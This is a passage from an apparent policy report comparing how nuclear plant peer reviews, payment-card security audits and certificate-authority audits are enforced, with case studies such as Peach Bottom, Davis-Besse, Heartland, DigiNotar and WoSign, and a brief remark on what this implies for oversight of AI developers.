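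The NRC did not vote to allow a restart until April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. This included plant modifications, replacement electricity and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. The whole fine was equal to only 0.5% of that total, so almost all of the penalty came from losing the right to run the plant.

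INPO had identified the company's senior management as the underlying problem at least a year before the shutdown, but it had no penalty large enough to make those managers act. The NRC had legal power throughout, yet a $30,000 fine it proposed in 1984 for operating violations did not fix the plant's problems either. Once the plant was shut, the company could not earn money from it until the NRC was satisfied, and INPO kept pressing on the same management failures that Zech blamed. The effects of the two bodies after March 1987 are hard to separate, but the shutdown was probably decisive because more than two years of private warnings had failed before it.

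### Rees's argument, and the trouble with testing it

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known defence of this system. Rees drew on well over 100 interviews. He describes the industry's safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and presents INPO as a powerful force behind the improvement that followed. He calls the approach communitarian regulation, in which companies hold each other to common standards because they share a fate. The argument most often drawn from his book is that peer pressure worked because executives who ignored their peers still had to worry that the NRC could close their plants.

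Peach Bottom fits this argument well, but it is one case. Every American utility that operates a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with outsiders as they did in the chemical industry.

The industry's safety record has improved. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Since 2020, there have been on average about half as many sudden reactor shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s. King lists better maintenance, modified plants and extra safety equipment among the causes. INPO may have encouraged all of these changes, but so may the NRC and the utilities' own interest in keeping expensive plants running.

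### Davis-Besse: when both inspectors fail

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid over the reactor. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away the steel. The hole was about six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and reached the stainless steel lining. No accident followed, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

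An NRC inspection team found that evidence of the corrosion dated from 1998 or earlier, and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to discover it. The signs included filters clogged with boric acid and corrosion particles, and deposits on air coolers and on the lid itself. The NRC had also let the plant delay shutting down to inspect its tubes for cracks. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the NRC's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant operating experience.

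Spreading that kind of experience is one of INPO's main jobs. If it kept to the 17-month interval, it evaluated Davis-Besse two or three times between the start of 1998 and the discovery. Because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, the public cannot readily tell whether its teams missed the corrosion, or saw signs of it and failed to persuade the company to act. Failing to persuade the company would be a failure of enforcement like the one at Peach Bottom.

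Davis-Besse also exposes a gap in the argument drawn from Rees, because a regulator's power to close a plant strengthens peer inspection only when somebody recognises the danger. Two inspectors are much less likely to miss a problem than one if they make their mistakes independently, but here the NRC, the industry and the plant all overlooked the same kind of evidence. Afterwards the NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, and the plant stayed shut while the company replaced the lid and worked on its safety culture.

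### The bargain over secrecy

INPO began sharing its reports with the NRC in 1982. Two years later the Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, failed to obtain copies from the agency and sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The court held that commercial information a company voluntarily gives the government is exempt from release if the company would not normally make it public. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in March 1993.

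The argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that INPO compiles its reports from frank comments by plant employees. A technician who expects a remark to appear in a newspaper or an enforcement notice may keep quiet about a colleague's mistake. Managers may also argue over every sentence of a public report instead of fixing the fault.

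For that reason the NRC also limits its own use of the reports. GAO found in 1991 that NRC inspectors stationed at the plants had to read INPO's evaluations and check that the utility had reported every significant safety issue to the agency. They could not keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. Employees could therefore speak to INPO with less fear of giving evidence against their employer, while the NRC could still learn of serious dangers.

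The court's ruling gave the agency a further reason not to demand the reports. The Justice Department explained that the new protection covered only voluntary submissions. Under an older test, information that an agency required was still protected only if disclosure would cause competitive harm or make information harder to obtain in future. The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in 2019, so the difference between voluntary and required submissions now matters less.

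Opponents object that the public cannot check the inspectors' work. Tom Walsh, co-chair of a citizens' group that wanted to close the Nine Mile One reactor in New York, complained that an industry group had become the watchdog and removed the public scrutiny that the law guarantees. GAO found that over two years the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the utilities. One case involved faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. Because INPO's notices are not public, as the NRC's are, the utilities learned that the problem might affect other plants but the public did not. Much of the factual information about individual events was still available elsewhere, because plants must report them to the NRC.

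GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out. The 2007 agreement partly followed this recommendation. It bars the agency from withholding a notice solely because INPO has covered the subject, but lets it take that into account. This seems a sensible way to divide the information, since employees' comments can stay private without much loss to the public, but there's little reason to hide a known equipment fault.

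### Where else the arrangement could work

INPO worked under unusually favourable conditions. Its few members ran similar plants, so an engineer from one could recognise bad practice at another, and lessons from one often applied elsewhere. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes. An accident anywhere threatened them all, and every plant needed a licence from an agency that could shut it down.

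Most industries lack at least one of these conditions. The chemical association's members ran very different plants, and no regulator like the NRC backed its code as a whole. AI developers are few and share a reputation, but they compete directly, guard their methods closely and need no federal licence to train a model. An association of AI developers could copy INPO's visits and closed meetings fairly easily, but it could not create the threat of a shutdown on its own.

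Even the nuclear industry is losing some of these advantages. Place says INPO has had little contact with some new reactor companies, especially developers of very small reactors. They want to protect their designs, so INPO is drafting non-disclosure agreements with some of them. One new company, TerraPower, has joined INPO, as Nuclear News reports in *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

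### The regulator cuts its inspections

In February 2026 King proposed a 38% cut in the hours the NRC spends directly inspecting plants. At a typical two-reactor site, hours would fall from 2,012 a year to about 1,250. A 2024 law and a presidential order of May 2025 had required the agency to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome, and King argued that the industry's better record justified the change. At least two NRC inspectors would remain at each plant. The proposal would also reduce the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the type of damage found at Davis-Besse.

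Nilsen (2026) reported the dispute for CNN in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that inspections in areas such as security and radiation protection produced few findings because plants had these matters under control. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where regulators had let the operator of the Fukushima plant inspect itself and overlook safety problems before the 2011 disaster. An unnamed NRC employee said that federal inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed, but the employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

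A weakness in Groom's argument is that a plant can have few findings either because its managers are careful whether or not anyone visits, or because they expect an inspector. Only the first justifies fewer visits. NRC commissioner Matthew Marzano (2026) made a related point in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, writing that engineering inspections are meant to find equipment that is close to failing, so their value should not depend on how serious the findings are. He approved most of the changes but warned that together they meant "greater reliance on licensees" to find and correct their own faults.

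The commission approved the overhaul on 25 March 2026. It kept a team inspection of how plants correct known problems, which the staff had wanted to drop, but made it smaller and limited it to once every three years. It also moved the main engineering inspection from every year to every three years, as Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records. In April it decided to stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will then run these drills while the NRC observes.

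None of these decisions formally transfers any inspections to INPO, and Place said in January that INPO's relationship with the NRC had not changed since the presidential orders. But with fewer federal inspection hours, INPO's evaluations will make up a larger share of a plant's outside scrutiny, and the public cannot read them. The NRC can still close a plant, but its own inspectors will have fewer chances to find reasons to do so. Marzano asked for a review of the agency's agreement with INPO in light of the changes, and the commission ordered one to begin after an assessment due in December 2028.

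## Payment cards: security audits enforced by contract

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard use contracts to make merchants follow a common security standard and, in many cases, hire an outside assessor. Few shops can do without card payments, so the networks have power over merchants, much as the nuclear regulator had power over operators that ignored their peers because it could close their plants.

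### From network to bank to merchant

Visa released the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). The other networks had their own programmes, so a merchant that accepted several brands of card faced several sets of rules. In September 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa announced an independent council to manage a single standard, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). The five founders share ownership and governance of the council equally.

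The council writes the standard but does not enforce it. Microblink's *The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC)*, a vendor's guide, calls this the most common source of confusion about the system. The card networks enforce the standard, and each has made PCI DSS the technical part of its own compliance programme. A network's contract binds the acquiring bank, which processes a merchant's card payments, and the bank's contract binds the merchant. If a merchant does not comply, the network can charge the bank, and the bank can pass the charge on to the merchant.

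The council publishes no schedule of fines. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry sources that put the fines between $5,000 and $100,000 a month. They also point out that the acquiring bank has a conflict of interest, because the merchant it is supposed to police is also its customer and can switch to another bank. Trade associations that depend on members' dues have a similar conflict.

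### What the assessor checks

Larger merchants, and service providers that handle card data for others, must pass regular outside assessments, as Graves explains in a legal commentary. The networks set the threshold mainly by the number of transactions. Smaller merchants can usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. Everyone covered by the standard must also scan their systems frequently for technical weaknesses.

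The council trains and qualifies the assessors, and all five founding networks accept them. It also qualifies internal assessors, who examine their own employers. The council trained 7,539 people across all its courses in 2025, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

The version of the standard in force from 2019 to March 2024 had 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card data sent over public networks and testing security regularly. These were divided into 252 detailed requirements with 417 test procedures. The assessor interviews staff and examines settings, logs and scan results at a sample of the company's sites and systems, then records in a Report on Compliance whether each control is in place. If a company cannot meet a requirement as written for a genuine technical or business reason, it may use a compensating control instead.

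This is stricter than a SOC 2 examination, because the company does not choose its own controls and must meet every requirement that applies to it. But Verizon, which sells these assessments, concedes that whether a requirement is in place is still largely a matter of opinion and depends on how far the assessor is willing to probe.

### Heartland: certified, breached and struck off

Heartland Payment Systems processed more than 100 million card transactions a month for about 250,000 customers. Electronic Payments International reported that an assessor certified the company as compliant in April 2008, and that the company said it had passed in each of the previous five years. During 2008, criminals stole card data from its systems. Visa and MasterCard, not Heartland, identified the theft through their own monitoring, according to SAP's *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data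 breach* (2009). Heartland announced the breach on 20 January 2009. Its chief executive said the company had been relying on its passing grade.

By 12 March, Visa had removed Heartland from its public list of compliant service providers. *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009) quotes Visa's terms. Heartland could keep processing Visa payments while on probation, and Visa would relist it once a qualified assessor had approved it again and it had met some related conditions. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) records that Visa relisted it on 4 May, less than two months after removing it. RBS WorldPay, another processor, obtained its certificate in June 2008, suffered a breach in November that exposed up to 1.5 million cardholders, and lost and regained its listing at about the same time as Heartland.

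Consumerist's *Visa Covers Butt By 'Delisting' Breached Credit Card Payment Processors* dismissed the removals as a way for Visa to protect itself from lawsuits, since the processors carried on much as before. But Visa had limited options, because cutting Heartland off would have disrupted payments at many businesses that had done nothing wrong and cost Visa some revenue. By contrast, the regulator of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, which stayed shut for two years, did not earn money from the plant's electricity. Expulsion is a more believable threat against a small merchant than against a processor of Heartland's size.

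The financial penalty was heavier. In January 2010 Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards (Visa 2010). MasterCard separately fined Heartland for failing, in MasterCard's view, to respond properly once it knew of the breach. Heartland called that fine "illegal".

The Visa settlement alone could equal 50 years of fines at the highest reported monthly rate. Park and Hastings leave such payments out when they compare the standard's penalties with those under European law, so they understate what a company can lose. The contracts make a careless processor pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the banks that issued the cards. But a company that skips its security work and happens to avoid a breach risks only the monthly fines, and only if its bank decides to act.

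### Target: suing the assessor

The American retailer Target had also been approved shortly before thieves stole 40 million of its customers' card numbers in 2013. Two months before the breach, the assessment firm Trustwave told Target that it complied with the standard, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*.

Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, which had issued some of the cards, sued Target and Trustwave in Chicago on 24 March 2014, seeking at least $5 million for the cost of cancelling and replacing cards. Target already faced about 100 lawsuits over the breach, but Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, noted that attempts to hold an assessor liable were rare. The banks had not hired Trustwave, so if they had won, assessors would have had to worry about lawsuits from anyone who bore the cost of a bad assessment, as well as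 from their clients.

The banks accused Trustwave of negligence and said it had been monitoring Target's systems. Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, replied in an open letter that Target had not outsourced its data security to the firm and that Trustwave had not monitored Target's network. Trustmark withdrew within days, and Green Bank followed on 31 March. Neither gave a reason, though Hemenway (2014), in *Banks withdraw suit against Trustwave, Target*, thought they withdrew because of McCullen's reply. The banks kept the right to sue again, but because they withdrew, the court never decided whether an assessor who wrongly passes a merchant is liable to banks harmed as a result.

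### Was any breached company compliant?

After the Heartland breach, Visa maintained that no breached company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2009), in *Pointer*, asked whether this was "a little revisionist history". At Visa's security summit that year, an executive named Richey acknowledged that Heartland had validated its compliance but blamed the breach on "the lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance". *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* reproduces the speech.

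Visa's claim could be true and still be weak evidence about why breaches happen. Suppose any company has a 1% chance of failing each of the 252 detailed requirements on a given day, and the failures are independent. The chance that it meets all of them is 0.99^252, or about 8%. An investigator who checked everything would find about 92% of companies non-compliant, whether or not anyone had broken into them. Real failures tend to cluster in badly run companies, so the share of fully compliant companies would be higher than 8%, but when a standard has hundreds of requirements, an investigator can still easily find a fault after a breach.

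Verizon's 2017 report, as summarised by Information Security Buzz, provides better evidence. It found that no organisation whose card breach Verizon had investigated was fully compliant at the time, and that the breached organisations did worse than others on 10 of the 12 main requirements. In 2016, 55.4% of the companies in Verizon's ordinary assessments were fully compliant. If compliance had nothing to do with breaches, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant would be 0.446^10, or about 1 in 3,000.

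This suggests that companies that meet the standard are safer, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A breach investigator knows which system failed and can examine it for weeks, while an ordinary assessor checks only a sample. Some companies that passed an ordinary assessment would probably have failed a forensic one.

A retailer choosing a processor in the summer of 2008 could have seen Heartland on Visa's list. The listing meant that an assessor had found the required controls in place in April, at least in the systems sampled, but not that they were still in place. If the intruders were already inside in April, the assessor missed them. If they arrived later, Heartland may have let its controls lapse, as Visa maintained, or its controls may have met the standard and not been good enough. Visa's position rules out that last possibility, and as long as investigators find non-compliance after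 every breach, no breach can count as evidence that the standard is too weak.

The certificate still had some value, because preparing for an assessment forces a company to fix problems. But it was a poor basis for trusting a processor months later, and the network that had published Heartland's approval could afterwards say it was no longer valid.

### How quickly compliance decays

Verizon has published the longest-running figures on this problem. They come from interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before a company's annual assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment.

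| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check (%) | Average share of controls missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4 | 6.8 |
| 2016 | 55.4 | 5.8 |
| 2017 | 52.2 | 7.2 |
| 2018 | 36.7 | 7.2 |
| 2019 | 27.9 | 7.7 |
| 2020 | 43.4 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 38.9 | 5.9 |
| 2022 | 32.4 | 3.2 |
| 2023 | 14.3 | 4.5 |

Earlier results were also poor. According to Digital Transactions, 92.5% of companies failed the interim check in Verizon's 2013 report, and 80% failed in its 2015 report. In most years, then, most companies that had passed their last assessment had at least one fault by the interim check. They could repair the faults before the annual assessment and pass again. Verizon describes companies that attend to their controls only at the end of the cycle to get a clean result.

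The last column of the table is less alarming, because it shows that the average company had more than 95% of its controls in place in 2023. Whether the missing controls mattered would depend on which they were, but the weakest area should worry a bank. Only 47.6% of companies fully met the requirement to test their systems and networks regularly, compared with 90.5% for encrypting card data in transmission. This makes sense because encryption mostly keeps working once someone has set it up, while staff must repeat the tests every few months.

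Verizon has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells card security assessments, and evidence that compliance decays gives companies a reason to buy more of them. It advertises in *Protect payment card data and your business* (2024) that it has sold these assessments since 2002 and employs more than 100 assessors. The other five contributors to the 2024 data were also assessment companies. Verizon admits it does not know what share of the world's assessments it covers.

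The sample also appears to have shrunk. In 2018 Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year to its database, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The percentages in the 2024 report are consistent with samples of only about 35 organisations in 2022 and 65 in 2023. The drop to 14.3% may partly reflect which companies were included. Verizon attributes part of the drop to the extra work of moving to a new version of the standard.

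Park and Hastings take the 32.4% figure for 2022 as a sign that contracts enforce security less well than law does. They compare it with a "success rate" of 92% for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. But they calculated the HIPAA figure from the number of penalties, about 22 in a year among 2.5 to 3 million organisations, multiplied by an arbitrary factor. An agency that never punished anybody would score 100% by this method, so the comparison can't show whether health companies comply more often than merchants do.

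### Version 4 of the standard

Version 4, published in March 2022, is meant to counter decay by requiring more evidence that a company can quickly detect and repair a failed control. It also lets companies design their own controls if these meet the requirement's objective, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement. The old version expired in March 2024, and 51 of the new requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025, according to the security vendor Consilien's *PCI DSS 4.0 Requirements Checklist for 2026*. Version 4.0.1 is now the only one in force. Companies must now list and authorise the scripts that run on their payment pages, because thieves have used such scripts to copy card numbers as customers type them.

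In January 2025, shortly before the deadline, the council made what it calls "targeted updates" in response to industry feedback. It also created a task force on online shops to adapt its priorities to the practical difficulties of the newest requirements. No figures comparable to Verizon's series appear to exist yet for version 4, so it is too early to say whether companies keep their controls in place for longer.

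### The states that made it law

Three states have written some or all of the standard into law. Minnesota acted first, in 2007. Its law forbids businesses to keep certain card data after a transaction. A company that breaks this rule and suffers a breach must reimburse the banks for reasonable costs such as replacing cards. Businesses with fewer than 20,000 card transactions a year are exempt, according to American Spa's *Minnesota First to Make PCI Compliance Law*. A Texas bill to require compliance with PCI DSS passed the state House, also in 2007, but failed in the Senate.

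Nevada has gone further since 1 January 2010 by requiring businesses that accept cards there to comply with the whole standard, and it was the only state to do so at the time, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Nevada and New Hampshire Data Security and Privacy Laws Take Effect* (2010). Washington passed a law similar to Minnesota's in March 2010.

Minnesota's statute gives a bank that issues cards its own claim against a merchant that loses card data. The bank normally has no contract with that merchant, so it would otherwise depend on the card network to recover its money. Nevada's law makes a private standard compulsory, but the card networks can still change that standard, and whether a merchant has met its legal duty still depends largely on an assessor's opinion or the merchant's own questionnaire. No study appears to have measured whether breaches became less common in any of the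 three states.

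## Website certificates: accounting-firm audits enforced by browsers

Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Outside auditors, many of them accounting firms, examine each authority every year against written security criteria. These audits are the closest precedent for having accounting firms check security commitments. Browser makers have the same kind of power over certificate authorities as card networks have over merchants, and they have used it more forcefully.

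### Why one careless authority endangers every website

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server presents a certificate, a file that links the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. An authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser comes with a list of trusted authorities, called a root store, and accepts a certificate if its signature leads back to one of them.

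A browser accepts a certificate for any domain from any authority it trusts, so a bank that chooses a careful authority can still be harmed by another's mistake. According to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), browsers trusted dozens of authorities directly and hundreds indirectly, and an intruder who took over any one of them could forge a certificate for any site. If 200 authorities each had an independent 0.5% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

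### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Most of the large commercial certificate authorities and browser makers formed the CA/Browser Forum in 2005 (PKI Consortium, 2013). The forum's Baseline Requirements set minimum rules for issuing certificates. Two schemes turn these rules into audit criteria. Accounting firms carry out attestations under WebTrust, and accredited assessors use standards from ETSI, a European standards body.

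Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root store and have the final say over which certificate authorities are in it, as Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?* explains. Neither the forum nor an auditor can remove an authority from a browser. The browser makers require audits because it helps to hear from someone who has visited the authority. This is contract-based enforcement in the sense used earlier, since an authority needs the browsers to accept its certificates.

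The browser makers also decide how much a bad audit matters. In early 2016 the payment company Worldpay needed eight certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing algorithm that the forum had banned from 1 January. After a public discussion, the browser makers reluctantly let the security company Symantec issue them and agreed to accept the qualified audit opinion that would result. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes this exception in its account of another authority that secretly broke the same ban.

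### DigiNotar: certified and already insecure

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. PricewaterhouseCoopers certified that DigiNotar's system for issuing certificates complied with two ETSI standards, and DigiNotar displayed the result on its website.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's servers in June 2011 and created at least 531 rogue certificates, the first on 10 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. DigiNotar revoked some of these but kept the breach secret. On 27 July it was apparently assured that its systems were clean and that the last trace of the hackers dated from 22 July. That later proved wrong. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* notes that the Dutch regulator, OPTA, named PricewaterhouseCoopers as DigiNotar's regular auditor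 but did not say who had given this assurance.

The public learned of the breach from a Gmail user in Iran. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) recounts that he posted on a forum after his browser warned him about a DigiNotar certificate for Google. Some browsers had the correct keys for Google and a few other popular sites written into their code, so they could detect a forged Google certificate but would have accepted forgeries for most other sites. Attackers had used the forged Google certificate to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses. The Dutch government and the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

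PricewaterhouseCoopers probably missed some of DigiNotar's weaknesses when it audited the company. The breach alone doesn't prove this, because intruders sometimes get into well-run companies. But OPTA found that DigiNotar had failed to comply on quite a few points with one of the two standards PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified it as meeting, and the security firm Fox-IT found that the company had not taken basic security measures. DigiNotar's security may have declined after its last audit, but basic measures rarely disappear in a few months. In an earlier report on DigiNotar, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) had warned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that its conclusions might not hold in future.

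State oversight also failed to find the breach. DigiNotar had been registered with OPTA since 2003, yet the Dutch government learned of the intrusion only on 29 August. Two days later OPTA demanded the latest audit report, according to ACM's decision on ending the registration (*Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*).

### How public logs expose a bad certificate

Google's users had some protection because browsers treated Google as a special case. A team at Google under Ben Laurie created certificate transparency, which lets every domain owner find forged certificates.

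Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a nearly finished copy to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry within a set time, usually a day. The authority then adds the timestamps to the finished certificate. Browsers that require the timestamps show a warning if they are missing, so an authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs.

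The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot secretly alter or delete old ones. The log's software calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had saved an earlier version could detect it. An operator can prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one with only about 30 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number that remain.

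Monitoring services copy the logs in full and search them for their customers' domain names. A bank alerted to a certificate it never ordered knows that something is wrong without asking the authority that issued it. *F-PKI* (2021) points out that the bank has to trust the monitoring service to search properly. The logs can't prevent forgery, and an attacker may be able to use a forged certificate until somebody notices.

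### WoSign: the browser maker rejects the auditor too

On 17 August 2016, the software-hosting company GitHub told Google that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google and Mozilla then investigated in public with help from outside researchers, according to *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016).

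The GitHub certificate came from a bug that let applicants prove control of one domain and then add any other domain to the order. An applicant had found the bug by accident in June 2015. WoSign revoked the GitHub certificates a day after issuing them but did not look for the cause. It fixed the bug two months later, only as part of an unrelated update.

The investigators also found that WoSign had back-dated certificates to evade the SHA-1 ban. Browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016, but certificate authorities write the start date themselves. Mozilla noticed 62 WoSign certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. Staff normally approved certificates of this type by hand during Chinese working hours, with fewer approvals at lunchtime, but these 62 were spread over a full 24 hours.

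Six of the 62 certificates contained timestamps from transparency logs that were 10 to 28 days later than the certificates' start dates. WoSign had issued 898 certificates with such timestamps, and none of the others had a gap of more than 51 hours. WoSign first blamed delays and a software bug for the six, but later admitted that it had back-dated 64 certificates, some of them intentionally. The timestamps proved back-dating only for those six, so Mozilla had to rely on patterns in the public records for the other 56.

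Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists 13 confirmed or suspected problems, including one that turned out not to be WoSign's fault. The table shows how six of them were discovered and whether WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young in Hong Kong, had reported them.

| Fault | Certificates affected | Who raised it | Did the auditor report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates too far ahead | 1,132 | WoSign | Yes |
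| Duplicate serial numbers | 392 | Someone outside WoSign | Yes |
| Wrong or missing policy identifiers | Most or all | Google | No |
| Weak test of who controlled a website | At least 72 | A researcher | No |
| Unchecked domains added to orders | 33 | An applicant | No |
| Server software nearly five years old | None identified | A researcher | No |

WoSign had told its auditor about the expiry dates, which did not break the forum's rules. The auditor missed both faults that let people obtain certificates for domains they didn't control. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, said these were too technical for most auditors to find. Mozilla replied that an authority has to disclose such problems to its auditor. It blamed the auditor for missing the wrong identifiers and the old software, because the identifiers were visible in the certificates and the audit criteria required security updates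 within six months.

In October 2016 Mozilla and Google announced that their browsers would reject new certificates from WoSign and from StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority that WoSign had secretly bought. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) also says that Mozilla will no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong, a decision that does not affect the firm's other offices. Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance* still lists the Hong Kong office as the only auditor Mozilla refuses.

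Refusing an auditor's reports is quicker than suing the auditor. The banks that sued Target's assessor would have had to prove negligence in court, and they withdrew before a ruling. Mozilla only had to stop accepting the audit office's reports. Certificate authorities that want to be included in Firefox have little reason to hire an office whose reports Mozilla won't accept, so Mozilla's decision alone can end that part of the office's business.

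Mozilla's proposed terms for readmitting WoSign also changed who would choose the auditors. The accounting firm would need Mozilla's approval, and Mozilla would choose the security firm that reviewed WoSign's code. WoSign would have to record every certificate in at least two logs outside its control, one of them run by Google.

### Symantec and Entrust: slower removals of larger firms

Symantec was a much bigger authority. In September 2015 it emerged that the company had issued test certificates that broke the forum's rules. Google spotted one of them, for its own domain, in the transparency logs. Symantec's audits for the year to November 2015 did report some violations. According to Mozilla, these included failing to review system logs and continuing to issue certificates for names used only inside private networks after the deadline to stop. Symantec's managers had listed both in the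 statement that the auditors examined, so the auditors may just have repeated what the company told them.

Some certificate authorities had a more basic fault: they relied on resellers to check who controlled a domain. In 2011 an attacker broke into several resellers for Comodo, another authority, and obtained certificates for Google, Yahoo and Skype sites. Comodo then stopped relying on resellers for these checks. Symantec continued to do so, which contributed to browsers' loss of trust in it in 2017, according to SSLMate, a certificate-monitoring company. Symantec then lost its certificate business.

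Browsers stopped trusting WoSign within ten weeks of GitHub's message, but they kept trusting Symantec for about two years after its test certificates came to light. WoSign had deceived the browser makers, which made their decision easier. Symantec's size probably also contributed to the difference, because far more websites needed time to find another supplier.

Chrome stopped trusting Entrust in 2024, although Entrust had had no break-in or forgery like the one at DigiNotar. Google said it had seen six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, in a statement quoted in *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* on Michael Tsai's blog. Entrust made new commitments, but Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* dismissed them as too similar to commitments Entrust had already failed to keep. Google relied on incident reports that Entrust had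 to publish, so it did not need an auditor to find the faults. Chrome blocked newly issued Entrust certificates from 12 November 2024, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Apple and Mozilla also dropped Entrust, which sold its certificate business to its competitor Sectigo.

Chrome removed two more authorities in 2025, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, for almost the same reasons as Entrust. It rejected certificates they issued after 31 July (The Hacker News, *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues*, 2025). Apple had already stopped trusting one of Netlock's root certificates in November 2024.

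In a 2026 case that was closer to a voluntary exit, Firmaprofesional reported that seven of the certificates it used to sign others, including ones for time-stamping and smart-card login, did not comply with policy. It accepted Chrome's planned phase-out of the affected group after 30 September 2026 instead of asking for an exemption.

### What the logs catch and what audits catch

In all four cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the annual audit. But these are the most notorious failures, and they would not include an authority that quietly fixed a problem after an audit, so they can't show how many faults audits prevent.

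No study appears to have measured how often auditors reported a fault before it became public. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, examined more than 1,300 instances of certificate authorities' behaviour and found several authorities whose business models favoured issuing certificates over following the rules. This finding helps explain why faults occur, but it doesn't show how often auditors find them.

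*A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) calls formal audits "rather blunt tools" for preventing or detecting wrongly issued certificates and says that public logs have worked better. Much of the difference is that auditors check only a sample of certificates. If an authority issues 100,000 certificates in a year and 33 are faulty, a random sample of 25 has less than a 1% chance of including a faulty one, and an auditor would need to sample about 2,100 for an even chance. A domain owner checking the logs has to recognise only one unfamiliar certificate for their own domain.

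Faults can also go unreported even when someone knows about them. *Misissuance of certificates*, a message on the forum's mailing list, describes problems that outsiders reported privately to authorities. The authorities revoked the certificates, but the problems never appeared in an audit report because they fell outside the sample, and the writer knew of no rule that required an authority to tell its auditor. Auditors could find some of these cases by asking why an authority had revoked certificates. Rowley (2019), in *Auditor letters and incident reports*, adds that an auditor may consider an incident too minor to mention, or the incident may break a Mozilla rule that the audit criteria don't cover. As one remedy, he discusses requiring managers to list every incident in the statement that the auditor examines.

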